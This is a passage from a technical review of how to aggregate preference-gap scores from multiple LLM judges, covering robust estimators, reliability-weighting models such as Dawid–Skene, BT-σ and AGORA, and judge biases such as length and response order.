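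*DLawBench* scores mostly come from yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lawyer asked about a particular fact, and a mean of 0.67 makes little sense for them. It makes more sense as a preference gap, because if two judges see a large difference and the third sees none, there is some reason to doubt the label, and a lower β reflects that doubt.

The median also wastes scores when some judges generally score higher than others. If one of three judges is almost always the most generous and another almost always the strictest, the median will be the third judge's score on nearly every pair, and the developer will have paid for two judges that have little effect. The mean uses all three scores, and a constant difference between judges shifts every pair's mean by the same amount. This is a good reason for He and colleagues' choice, provided that no judge fails badly.

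The same problem can arise with templates. GPT-5-mini's lowest score for the award-winner pair came from the learning-signal template. That score may be a correct answer to the different question in that template, but the median leaves it out just as it would leave out an error.

### The cost of the median

When nothing has gone wrong, the median is less precise than the mean. The usual measure is relative efficiency, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median. If three scores have independent, normally distributed errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the variances are

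$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{3} \approx 0.333\,\sigma^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{median}) = \Big(1 - \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2 \approx 0.449\,\sigma^2$$

The median of three scores has about 74% of the mean's efficiency, which makes it as precise as the mean of about 2.2 scores. A developer who runs three templates and takes the median therefore loses most of the benefit of one of them. Park and colleagues note that the efficiency falls to about 64% in large samples.

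The three scores come from the same judge, so they probably share some of their error. Neither the mean nor the median can remove the shared part, which makes the difference between them smaller. If half of the error variance is common to the three templates, the median's efficiency relative to the mean rises to about 92%. The median then protects against an outlying score with little loss of precision, but using several templates also helps less under either rule.

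The median of three templates' scores offers no protection if two of them err in the same direction. Suppose the right gap is 0.05 and the judge returns 0.05, 0.88 and 0.90. The median is 0.88, which is further off than the mean of 0.61. This could easily happen, because a judge that misreads a response under one template may well misread it under another. The median protects against errors caused by the wording of one template, but not against errors caused by the judge misunderstanding the text.

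### Trimmed means and Huber's estimator

He and colleagues propose several other rules in an appendix but do not test them. Their experiments use only single scores, the median over templates, the mean over judges, and the last two combined.

One proposal is the trimmed mean, which drops the $r$ lowest and $r$ highest of $n$ scores and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the scores in order, it is

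$$\frac{1}{n-2r}\sum_{i=r+1}^{n-r} x_{(i)}$$

A trimmed mean, which drops the $r$ highest and $r$ lowest scores, suits a panel with many scores and an occasional extreme one, since it withstands $r$ bad scores and still averages most of the good ones. Choosing $r$ is difficult because trimming too few scores leaves errors in and trimming too many discards good scores. With only three judges, the only way to trim is to remove one score from each end, which leaves just the median. A trimmed mean could still be useful across all nine scores.

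Huber's estimator reduces the influence of extreme scores without dropping them. It chooses the value $\mu$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(x_i - \mu), \qquad \rho(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le t \\ t|u| - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 & \text{if } |u| > t \end{cases}$$

Scores within a distance $t$ of the result count as they would in a mean. A score further away has the same influence as one at exactly distance $t$. With $t = 0.1$, the scores 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90 give 0.105, which is also the mean of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.205. The outlier raises this result slightly, whereas it raises the mean a lot and the median hardly at all.

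Huber's estimator gives the mean when $t$ is very large and the median when $t$ is very small. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives a breakdown point of 1/2 for the class of estimators that includes Huber's, the same as the median's in large samples. Huber's estimator is therefore a good candidate for combining three judges that normally differ a little and occasionally fail badly. Three scores are too few to show what a normal difference is, so a developer would have to set $t$ from the spread of scores across the whole dataset.

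All these rules give similar results for the award-winner pair:

| Rule | Combined gap | β |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine scores | 0.565 | 0.183 |
| Trimmed mean of all nine, one dropped from each end | 0.579 | 0.186 |
| Median over templates, then mean over judges | 0.590 | 0.189 |
| Median over templates, then Huber over judges ($t = 0.1$) | 0.625 | 0.199 |
| Median over templates, then median over judges | 0.630 | 0.200 |
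| Median of all nine scores | 0.630 | 0.200 |

Pairs on which one judge fails completely would separate the rules much more, but He and colleagues don't report how common they are.

### Fixed weights and additive offsets

If some judges are known to be better than others, a developer can give them more weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_j a_j\,\beta_{ij}}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $\beta_{ij}$ is the temperature from judge $j$ and $a_j \ge 0$ is that judge's weight. Templates can have weights too. He et al. suggest setting a judge's weight by how often the judge agrees with a small set of human ratings, or by how consistent its scores are across templates. Consistency alone is a poor guide. For example, Gemini-2.0-Flash's identical scores for the award-winner pair may mean that it is reliable or that its scores depend little on the instructions. Weights can also be estimated from the judges' scores,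 without human ratings.

Fixed weights suit a panel whose judges differ in quality in a stable, measured way. They don't protect against a judge suddenly failing, and they make the failure worse if that judge has a large weight. A judge with half the total weight can move β by up to 0.135, compared with 0.09 under equal weights.

Judges may also differ in how generous they are. He and colleagues propose an additive model for this:

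$$g_{ijk} = g_i + b_j + d_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $g_i$ is the pair's underlying gap, $b_j$ is how far judge $j$ tends to score above or below the others, $d_k$ is the same for template $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the remainder. The developer fits all the terms together by regularised least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared remainders plus a penalty on large estimates, and then converts the estimated $g_i$ to a temperature.

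The model appears to correct for generous judges, but it would change little in SP²DPO. Every pair there has a score from every judge under every template, so the same offsets enter every pair's total. Setting the derivative with respect to $g_i$ to zero, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, gives

$$\hat g_i = \frac{9\,\bar g_i - C}{9 + \lambda}$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the plain mean of the pair's nine scores and $C$ is the same for all pairs. The estimates therefore rank the pairs exactly as the plain mean does.

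The additive model is useful when different judges score different pairs, for example to save money. Suppose one judge tends to score 0.1 too high and gives a pair 0.70, while another tends to score 0.1 too low and gives a different pair 0.65. The corrected gaps are 0.60 and 0.75, so the order reverses. Subtracting the offsets before taking a median would also help. If one template always scores lowest, its score is never the median, but after the correction any template's score can be the median. The model can't correct a judge that squeezes all its scores into a narrow range, because that requires multiplying the scores as well as shifting them.

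### Damping by disagreement

The scores also show how much a judge varies from one template to another, and a developer may want to train less on pairs where it varies a lot. He and colleagues propose multiplying each judge's median gap by a factor that falls as disagreement rises:

$$\tilde g_{ij} = g_{ij}\, e^{-\lambda D_{ij}}, \qquad D_{ij} = \operatorname{median}_k \big|g_{ijk} - g_{ij}\big|$$

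Here $g_{ij}$ is the judge's median over templates, $D_{ij}$ is the typical distance of its scores from that median, and $\lambda$ sets the damping strength. They also offer $1/(1+\lambda D_{ij})$ as a gentler factor.

Damping suits data in which disagreement is a sign of bad labels, but $D$ measures disagreement poorly with only three templates. For the scores 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90, the distances from the median are 0.01, 0 and 0.84, so $D$ is only 0.01. With $\lambda = 5$, the gap falls by about 5%. GPT-5-mini's scores for the award-winner pair are much closer together, but their distances are 0, 0.315 and 0.09, so $D$ is 0.09 and the gap falls by about 36%. $D$ is as resistant to outliers as the median, so it misses the extreme disagreement it should detect. The standard deviation would rank the two cases correctly, since it is more than twice as large for the first set of scores.

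*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers some evidence that agreement between prompts helps to identify reliable scores. It compared several ways of combining scores across paraphrases of the same judging prompt. One rule accepts a score only if more than half of the paraphrases produce it. On three datasets, the accepted scores had correlations with human scores of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the mean. But the rule gives no score when there is no majority, so its correlations leave out the hardest cases. A version that uses the mean in those cases had correlations of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, better than the mean alone on only one dataset. The results support giving less weight to pairs on which prompts disagree, but not replacing averages with votes.

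Damping can also count the same doubt again, since a judge's low confidence has already reduced the effective gap.

### The scale used for averaging

The result of averaging depends on the scale of the numbers. Suppose two judges estimate the probability that the preferred response is better at 0.99 and 0.60. The mean is 0.795. Alternatively, a developer could convert each probability $p$ to log-odds, average those, and convert back:

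$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.60, \qquad \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41, \qquad \sigma\Big(\frac{4.60 + 0.41}{2}\Big) \approx 0.92$$

Log-odds are differences in reward under the Bradley–Terry model, so averaging the judges' log-odds averages their estimates of the reward difference. Averaging their probabilities instead gives the chance that the preferred response is better if one picks a judge at random and accepts its probability.

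Averaging log-odds gives very confident judges much more influence than averaging probabilities does. If the first judge raises its estimate from 0.99 to 0.9999, the mean probability barely changes, but the log-odds result rises from 0.92 to 0.99. At a probability of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite and that judge alone decides the outcome. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer for judges that tend to be overconfident. With an odd number of scores, the median is the same on both scales because the same score is in the middle.

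SP²DPO's gaps are not probabilities, but there is a similar question about how to average its temperatures. They cover a tenfold range and multiply the implicit margin, so one could reasonably average their logarithms. For the award-winner pair, this changes β only from 0.189 to 0.186. For the dog replies with one judge stuck at 1, it gives 0.105, compared with 0.143 for the ordinary mean. Averaging logarithms reduces the effect of a judge stuck high but increases the effect of one stuck low.

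The order of multiplying and taking the median also affects the score. He et al. multiply magnitude by confidence for each template and then take the median, which gives 0.072 for GPT-5-mini on the dog replies. Multiplying the median magnitude (0.12) by the median confidence (0.72) gives 0.086.

*JudgeMoE* (2026) combines judges at an even earlier stage, pooling their probabilities for all possible scores before calculating a single number. This preserves information about each judge's uncertainty, including whether another score was almost as likely. With equal weights, the mean score under the pooled probabilities equals the mean of the judges' separate means, so the gain must come from unequal weights or from a final calculation other than the mean. The method needs access to the judges' token probabilities.

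### A median that does not match its scores

A worked example in the SP²DPO appendix seems to contain an error. The prompt asks whether the Indian dish palak paneer is a main course, a dessert or a snack. The preferred response correctly answers "main course", and the rejected one offers information about maize cobs. GPT-5-mini's effective gaps are 0.855, 0.81 and 0.9025, so the median is 0.855. The table instead gives 0.9025, the highest of the three.

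The other 17 judge medians in the six examples match their scores. This mismatch probably doesn't come from a misprint in one of the three template scores, because the table also lists each template's mean β over judges, and those means fit the scores as printed. The error also affects the pair's final β, which is 0.291. That value follows from 0.9025, while the correct median would give 0.287.

A difference of 0.004 would hardly affect training, and we can't tell from one example whether the same error occurs elsewhere in the 59,960 pairs. Readers can find the error only because He and colleagues printed every score that went into the result, since 0.291 would have looked plausible on its own.

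He and colleagues promise to release their full annotation file, including the combined values. With that file, anyone could recompute all 179,880 judge medians in seconds and try the untested rules without paying for another 540,000 scorings. Their own checklist also recommends publishing the judges' raw outputs, including failures, which the file leaves out. Those outputs would show which pairs the filters removed and how often each judge failed.

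## Weighting judges by reliability estimated from their own scores

Giving better judges more weight requires a measure of how good each one is, and most preference datasets have no human ratings to provide it. The judges' own scores can partly replace those ratings. If judges make mistakes independently, two of them agree more often than chance only because both respond to real quality, so a judge that often agrees with the others is probably reliable.

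### Reliability from agreement

The statisticians A. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene turned this idea into a method in 1979, for cases where several observers sort the same items into categories and nobody knows the right answers. Their model gives each judge a table of probabilities, which shows how often the judge gives each answer when the right category is 1, when it is 2, and so on. The fitting starts from the majority vote and repeats two steps:

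1. Take the current probabilities of the right answers and use them to fill in each judge's table.
2. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities of the right answers, so that more accurate judges count for more.

This kind of loop, known as expectation-maximisation or EM, stops when the estimates settle.

Suppose judges A and B each pick the better response 80% of the time, while judge C flips a coin. A and B agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and C agrees with each of them on 50%, so the agreement rates show that C is guessing. If either response is equally likely to be better beforehand, the votes mean the following:

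| Judges voting for the first response | Share of votes | Probability that it is better |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3/3 | 94% |
| A and B | 2/3 | 94% |
| A and C | 2/3 | 50% |
| B and C | 2/3 | 50% |

A vote count treats the last three rows alike, although the evidence is strong in one and absent in the other two. Weighting the judges gives a much better estimate of how certain the preference is, which matters more for training on gaps than picking the winner does. It doesn't pick winners more accurately here, since a majority vote and a weighted vote are both right 80% of the time.

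The judges' accuracies follow from the agreement rates. If judge $j$ is right with probability $p_j$, let $a_j = 2p_j - 1$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge. When errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the rate at which two judges agree minus the rate at which they disagree is the product of their $a$ values. Three judges give three products, and

$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}$$

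Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Two judges have only one product, so their separate accuracies are not identifiable. Three judges are enough only if all three are informative. In the example, the products are 0.36, 0 and 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. The 0.36 is consistent with A and B both being right 80% of the time, but also with one being right 95% of the time and the other 70%. In the second case, the stronger judge is right in 89% of their disagreements, compared with 50% when the two are equally accurate. SP²DPO has three judges, so if one were useless, the scores would not show which of the other two to trust more.

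The products also stay the same if every $a_j$ changes sign, so the method must assume the judges mostly beat chance. Its other main assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once the right answer is known, one judge's error doesn't help predict another's.

### BT-σ: one number per judge

Votes discard a judge's degree of certainty. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed a method for judges that give probabilities. It starts from a "soft" Bradley–Terry model. Let $s_i$ be the hidden quality of response $i$, and $p_{ij}^{(k)}$ the probability judge $k$ gives that response $i$ is better than response $j$. Soft Bradley–Terry chooses the qualities that maximise

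$$\sum_k \sum_{(i,j)} \Big[p_{ij}^{(k)} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + \big(1-p_{ij}^{(k)}\big)\log \sigma(s_j - s_i)\Big]$$

Because the logarithms are the same for every judge, summing over $K$ judges gives $K$ times the expression for a single judge whose probabilities are the panel's averages. Fitting the model to all the judges' probabilities therefore gives the same result as fitting it to their averages, so an unreliable judge counts as much as a reliable one.

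BT-σ replaces $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is a positive number for judge $k$, and $\sigma$ without a subscript is still the logistic function. If two responses differ in quality by 2, a judge with $\sigma_k = 1$ should put the better one at 88%, and a judge with $\sigma_k = 4$ should put it at only 62%. An optimiser finds the qualities and the judges' numbers together. At the best fit, every response satisfies

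$$\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\sum_j \left[p_{ij}^{(k)} - \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)\right] = 0$$

so the mismatch between a judge's probabilities and the model counts in proportion to $1/\sigma_k$. Only the ratios between judges matter, because doubling every quality and every $\sigma_k$ changes nothing.

A judge can have a large $\sigma_k$ because it contradicts itself or the rest of the panel, or merely because it is cautious. Suppose two judges rank all responses identically, but one assigns a preference 60% probability wherever the other assigns 90%. The bolder judge's $\sigma_k$ will be less than a fifth of the other's. Many judges are overconfident, so weights based on $\sigma_k$ can reflect boldness rather than accuracy.

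Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters on three datasets with human ratings:

- SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each.
- Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each.
- NovelEval tests the relevance of passages to 21 questions. They kept seven questions and excluded those on which all judges were close to random.

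The judges compared every pair within an article, conversation or question. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the qualities rated.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Soft Bradley–Terry | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, soft Bradley–Terry | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

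On SummEval and Topical-Chat, most of the improvement over the average comes from fitting a single ranking to all the comparisons, and the judge weights add only 0.011 and 0.014. The best judge alone does almost as well as the weighted panel on both datasets. On Topical-Chat, its score rises to 0.637 if the model uses only the judge's choice of winner and ignores its probabilities. A developer without labels wouldn't know which judge is best, but BT-σ reduces the harm from including bad ones. BT-σ also beat a version of soft Bradley–Terry that used human labels to calibrate each judge's probabilities. In a test of smaller panels on Topical-Chat, BT-σ gained 0.021 over soft Bradley–Terry with two judges but nothing with three.

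The fitted values of $1/\sigma_k$ correlated at 0.72 with the judges' individual performance on SummEval and at 0.90 with their self-consistency. A judge is inconsistent in this sense if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. BT-σ therefore measures consistency more directly than accuracy.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) include a similar parameter for each judge in a statistical model for ranking language models. They prove that the data determine the parameters up to a choice of scale and that the estimates converge to the right values as comparisons accumulate. Both results hold only if the statistical model describes the judges correctly.

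### AGORA: reliability and rating habits

SP²DPO's judges return scores, and judges may use a scoring scale differently. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, handles this with a model from educational testing. If item $i$ has hidden quality $\theta_i$, the chance that judge $j$ gives it a rating of at least $c$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge c \mid \theta_i) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{jc})$$

The discrimination $\alpha_j$ is the judge's reliability. The judge's ratings rise steeply with quality when $\alpha_j$ is large and hardly depend on quality when it is near zero. The thresholds $\beta_{jc}$ describe how the judge uses the scale. A lenient judge has low thresholds, so its 4 may indicate the same quality as a strict judge's 3.

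The fitting loop resembles Dawid and Skene's:

1. Set every discrimination to 1, and take starting thresholds from the mean ratings.
2. For each item, calculate how probable each of 150 quality levels is, given its ratings and the current judge parameters.
3. For each judge, find the discrimination and thresholds that best explain its ratings under those probabilities. A penalty keeps the discrimination finite when a judge's ratings are almost perfectly predictable.
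4. If the judges rated several dimensions, such as coherence and relevance, update the correlations between them, so that ratings on one can inform the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twelve times, then take each item's average quality and convert it back to the rating scale.

The resulting estimate is approximately a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_i \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\tilde Y_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \alpha_j^2\, v_{ij}$$

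Here $\tilde Y_{ij}$ is the quality that would best explain judge $j$'s rating taken alone. The factor $v_{ij}$ is large where the judge's ratings separate items well and small where the judge gives almost every item the same rating. Other things being equal, a judge with twice the discrimination gets four times the weight, and a judge that rates at random gets almost none.

Estimating weights adds errors of its own, so the plain mean can be better on a small dataset. Ahn measures accuracy by the squared correlation between the combined score and true quality. With $N$ items, AGORA falls short of the best possible accuracy by about $\kappa/N$, where $\kappa$ depends on the panel. The mean falls short by a fixed amount $\Delta$ however many items there are. AGORA therefore becomes more accurate when $N$ exceeds the break-even size

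$$N_c = \frac{\kappa}{\Delta}$$

In a simplified version of the model, $N_c$ is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the variation in the judges' reliability, so halving the variation makes $N_c$ about four times as large. If five judges have correlations with true quality of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the best possible accuracy is 0.793 and the mean reaches 0.744. The theory predicts that AGORA has a 50% chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. In 4,000 simulated datasets, it beat the mean 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% of the time with 100, slightly less often than predicted.

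The Dawid–Skene model needs more data than AGORA because it does not use the order of the ratings. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities per judge, while AGORA estimates one discrimination parameter and four thresholds. In one of Ahn's simulated settings where both models are correct, Dawid–Skene needs about twelve times as many items for the same accuracy.

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five real judges from ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panels rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries, Topical-Chat's 360 replies and 19,725 machine-translated passages from the WMT22 dataset. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings, first for samples of 50 items and then for all items.

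| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Mean without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| AGORA, each dimension separately | 0.540 / 0.564 | 0.723 / 0.718 | 0.450 / 0.439 |
| AGORA, full | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

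The full method also beat the median, a trimmed mean and three other statistical models, and it beat the mean in at least 95% of panels in every column. But a preference pair has only one gap score per judge, so AGORA can't gain from correlated dimensions. Without that gain, AGORA is at most 0.008 better than dropping the judge that agrees least with the others, and it is slightly worse on the 50-item WMT22 samples.

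Ahn also adapted AGORA to pairwise verdicts, treating "A is better", "tie" and "B is better" as three ordered ratings of the difference between two items. This version beat a Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter for each judge by 0.001 to 0.014.

### When most judges share a bias

All these estimates go wrong if judges agree for a reason other than quality. Suppose judges A and B are swayed by length, and judge C is not. Let $Q$ be a response's quality and $L$ its length, both standardised and unrelated to each other, and suppose the judges' standardised scores are

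$$A = 0.5Q + 0.7L + \text{noise}, \quad B = 0.5Q + 0.7L + \text{noise}, \quad C = 0.7Q + \text{noise}$$

C is the best judge. The correlation between A and B is 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74, and C's correlation with each of them is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the judges were conditionally independent, each correlation would be the product of the two judges' reliabilities, and the earlier formula would give A a squared reliability of 0.74 × 0.35 / 0.35 = 0.74.

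| Judge | True correlation with quality | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Each judge's weight is $r/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is its estimated reliability. These weights are optimal in Ahn's simplified model when the reliabilities are correct. Here they give each biased judge nearly seven times the influence of the good one. The weighted score correlates at 0.57 with quality and 0.73 with length. The plain mean does better, correlating at 0.70 with quality and 0.58 with length.

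With three judges, this problem can't be detected from the scores, because the model has three reliabilities to explain three correlations and so fits them perfectly. More data would only make the wrong weights more precise. With four judges, there are six correlations and four reliabilities, so a poor fit can show that something is wrong, but not which judges are causing it.

Qian and colleagues argue that BT-σ is less exposed because it relies on self-consistency, so a consistent judge can gain weight even when it disagrees with the majority. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also perfectly consistent, so it can gain weight too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known right answers, no method can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share. In panels containing two models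 from the same family, such as GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, Ahn found that AGORA still beat the mean in 96% of them on average. This suggests that AGORA tolerates mild dependence between judges, but panels with two related models out of five don't test how it handles a biased majority.

Adding more judges does not necessarily fix this either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which every judge beats chance, yet weighted voting still gets a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added. When the right answer is "yes", the judges vote almost unanimously, usually for "yes" but sometimes for "no". Weighted voting treats a near-unanimous "no" as overwhelming evidence for "no", although in this case near-unanimity in either direction points to "yes". The case is artificial, but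 real judges do share errors. In *JudgeMoE*'s tests, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.78.

### Modelling what judges share

Balasubramanian and colleagues model shared errors by adding a term for each pair of judges that makes their votes more or less likely to coincide, and they let these terms depend on the right answer. With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 82% under weighted voting to 90% on the relevance of passages, from 72% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% on the correctness of summaries. They advise developers to start with the independent model, look for correlations that it leaves unexplained, and check more complex models on a small labelled set. The pairwise terms can't be estimated with only three judges, because the independent model already uses all the information in three yes-or-no votes.

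*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of shared errors. It assumes that scores depend on hidden factors, which include quality and confounders such as length that affect several judges at once. The method separates these factors from links between particular judges, then by default treats the strongest factor as quality. This fails if the strongest factor is a shared bias. When that seems likely, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor.

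Their results, from panels of 11 to 20 small models, are good but uneven. On UltraFeedback scores, CARE's average error was 0.623, 9% lower than the mean's 0.686. The 26.8% reduction that they emphasise is relative to a majority vote. On PKU-BETTER, a set of preference pairs, one version of CARE was right 77.9% of the time and another 69.1%, compared with 72.6% for the mean. Dawid–Skene was right only 55.1% of the time there, which shows that estimated weights can do far worse than equal ones. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why, but shared errors could produce such a result. In Ahn's tests with five judges, CARE was no better than the mean on samples of 50 items.

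### Learning the weights from labels

Human labels make it unnecessary to treat agreement between judges as evidence of quality. *JudgeMoE* uses human scores to train a small network that sets the judges' weights separately for each example. Over ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, it raised the average rank correlation from 0.304 with equal weights to 0.383. Fixed weights that allow for correlated errors reached 0.341, as did the best single judge for each combination, but the differences from *JudgeMoE* were too uncertain to rule out chance. Adding a good judge could also lower the correlation. COMET, a specialised translation metric, had a correlation of 0.433 on its own, but adding it to the learned panel lowered the panel's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162.

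In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a preference score from the scores of ten judges, each of which rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. On 2,000 UltraFeedback examples, a small neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in preference scores, and a model that adds up a separate curve for each judge explained 57.5%. The judges' mean score, converted to the preference scale, explained 49.8%. A straight line fitted to the mean explained 54.4%, so more than half of the two models' improvement over the mean came from better scaling.

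The preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor, so these results don't show how well the method predicts human preferences. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions. A developer who trusted the learned weights could give safety almost no weight because the characters rarely based their scores on it. Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores and the training labels in separate tests, and the learned models performed well in the first but much less well in the second.

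### From ranking responses to scoring pairs

Most of these methods were built to rank or score many items, while a preference dataset usually has two responses per prompt. This difference matters most for methods that look for contradictions. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PGED, which represents each judge's preferences as weighted arrows between responses. According to a 2024 version of the paper, PGED adds up the judges' arrows, removes a minimal set so that no cycles remain, and ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it. Three small judges combined in this way outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B, and Hu and colleagues also used the method to select data for fine-tuning. With only two responses, however, PGED just removes the lighter of two opposing arrows, which amounts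 to a weighted vote for the winner and does not measure the gap.

BT-σ also has much less evidence to work with when each prompt has only two responses, because two responses can't form a cycle and any single probability fits some difference in quality perfectly. A developer would have to pool the data, using one $\sigma_k$ per judge across all prompts and a separate quality difference for each pair. The estimate of $\sigma_k$ would then depend on how the judge's probabilities compare with the other judges' on the same pairs, which makes boldness and shared bias harder to detect. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a developer could have the judges compare all six pairs for a few hundred prompts, estimate $\sigma_k$ from those comparisons, and use the estimates for the whole dataset.

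AGORA is easier to adapt to SP²DPO. Each pair would be an item, its true preference gap would be the hidden quality, and each judge's effective gap, sorted into perhaps ten levels, would be a rating. The thresholds would correct for a judge whose scores fall in too narrow a range, which additive offsets can't do. The weights would also be precise, since there are 59,960 pairs and AGORA's break-even sizes are often a few dozen items.

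Conditional independence is the weak assumption here, because all three SP²DPO judges receive the same "winner" label, and a wrong label can bias all their scores in the same direction. Treating the nine combinations of judge and template as nine judges would worsen the problem, because a model's agreement with itself across templates would look like reliability. It is safer to combine each judge's scores across templates first and then estimate one reliability per judge.

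Pooling also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every kind of prompt. Qian and colleagues found little benefit in giving each judge a separate $\sigma_k$ for each quality, such as coherence or fluency, but those are aspects of the same texts. Preference data mix mathematics, safety and creative writing, and a judge's reliability may vary more across these. The SP²DPO categories would allow separate estimates for, say, factuality and style, if each category has enough pairs.

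A small human-rated sample would reveal the worst failures. With 300 rated pairs, the standard error of a judge's correlation with human ratings is about 0.04 if the correlation is 0.5 and 0.03 if it is 0.7. That is precise enough to show that C is better than A and B in the length example, which no number of unlabelled pairs could do. It can't separate judges whose correlations differ by only 0.02 or 0.03, but weighting those judges equally loses little accuracy.

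## Biases that distort the measured gap

A judge is biased if something other than quality shifts its scores in a predictable direction, as length did for two of the three judges in the earlier example. Most studies of bias count how often it changes the winner. In SP²DPO the label has already fixed the winner, so a bias can change only the size of the gap and the judge's confidence in it, which is harder to notice than a change of winner.

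### Response order

Some judges favor whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers measure this by showing a judge the same pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models write summaries of nearly equal length for 200 recent Guardian science articles. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no ties allowed. The winner changed in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates of 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for the small model Llama3-8B.

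Random errors alone can't make a judge change its choice more than half the time when the order of the responses is swapped. If a judge picks response A with probability $p$ in either order, and its two choices are independent, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. A higher disagreement rate means that the judge leans towards one position.

The position a judge favors can depend on the layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the position next to the article. GPT-5-mini, which is also an SP²DPO judge, slightly favored the first position when the article came first (15% against 12%) and strongly favored the second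 when the article came last (40% against 8%). SP²DPO shows the prompt first and the preferred response right after it, so this judge's gaps may be slightly too large. But chat answers differ from summaries, and the disclosed label may matter more than position.

Suppose that being shown first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being judged better. The judge then gives the first of two equally good responses a 73% chance of being better, up from 50%. If the first response already had a 95% chance, it rises only to 98%. The bias therefore inflates small gaps more than large ones, which makes them harder to tell apart.

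The usual correction is to score both orders and average. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the judge gives to A being better when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ the probability that it gives to B being better when B comes first. Qian and colleagues apply this formula before fitting any ranking:

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{AB} + 1 - p_{BA}\big)$$

Suppose $p_{AB} = 0.80$ and $p_{BA} = 0.45$. The judge gives A an 80% chance in one order and a 55% chance in the other, so the average is $p' = 0.675$. A developer can average numerical gaps from the two orders in the same way.

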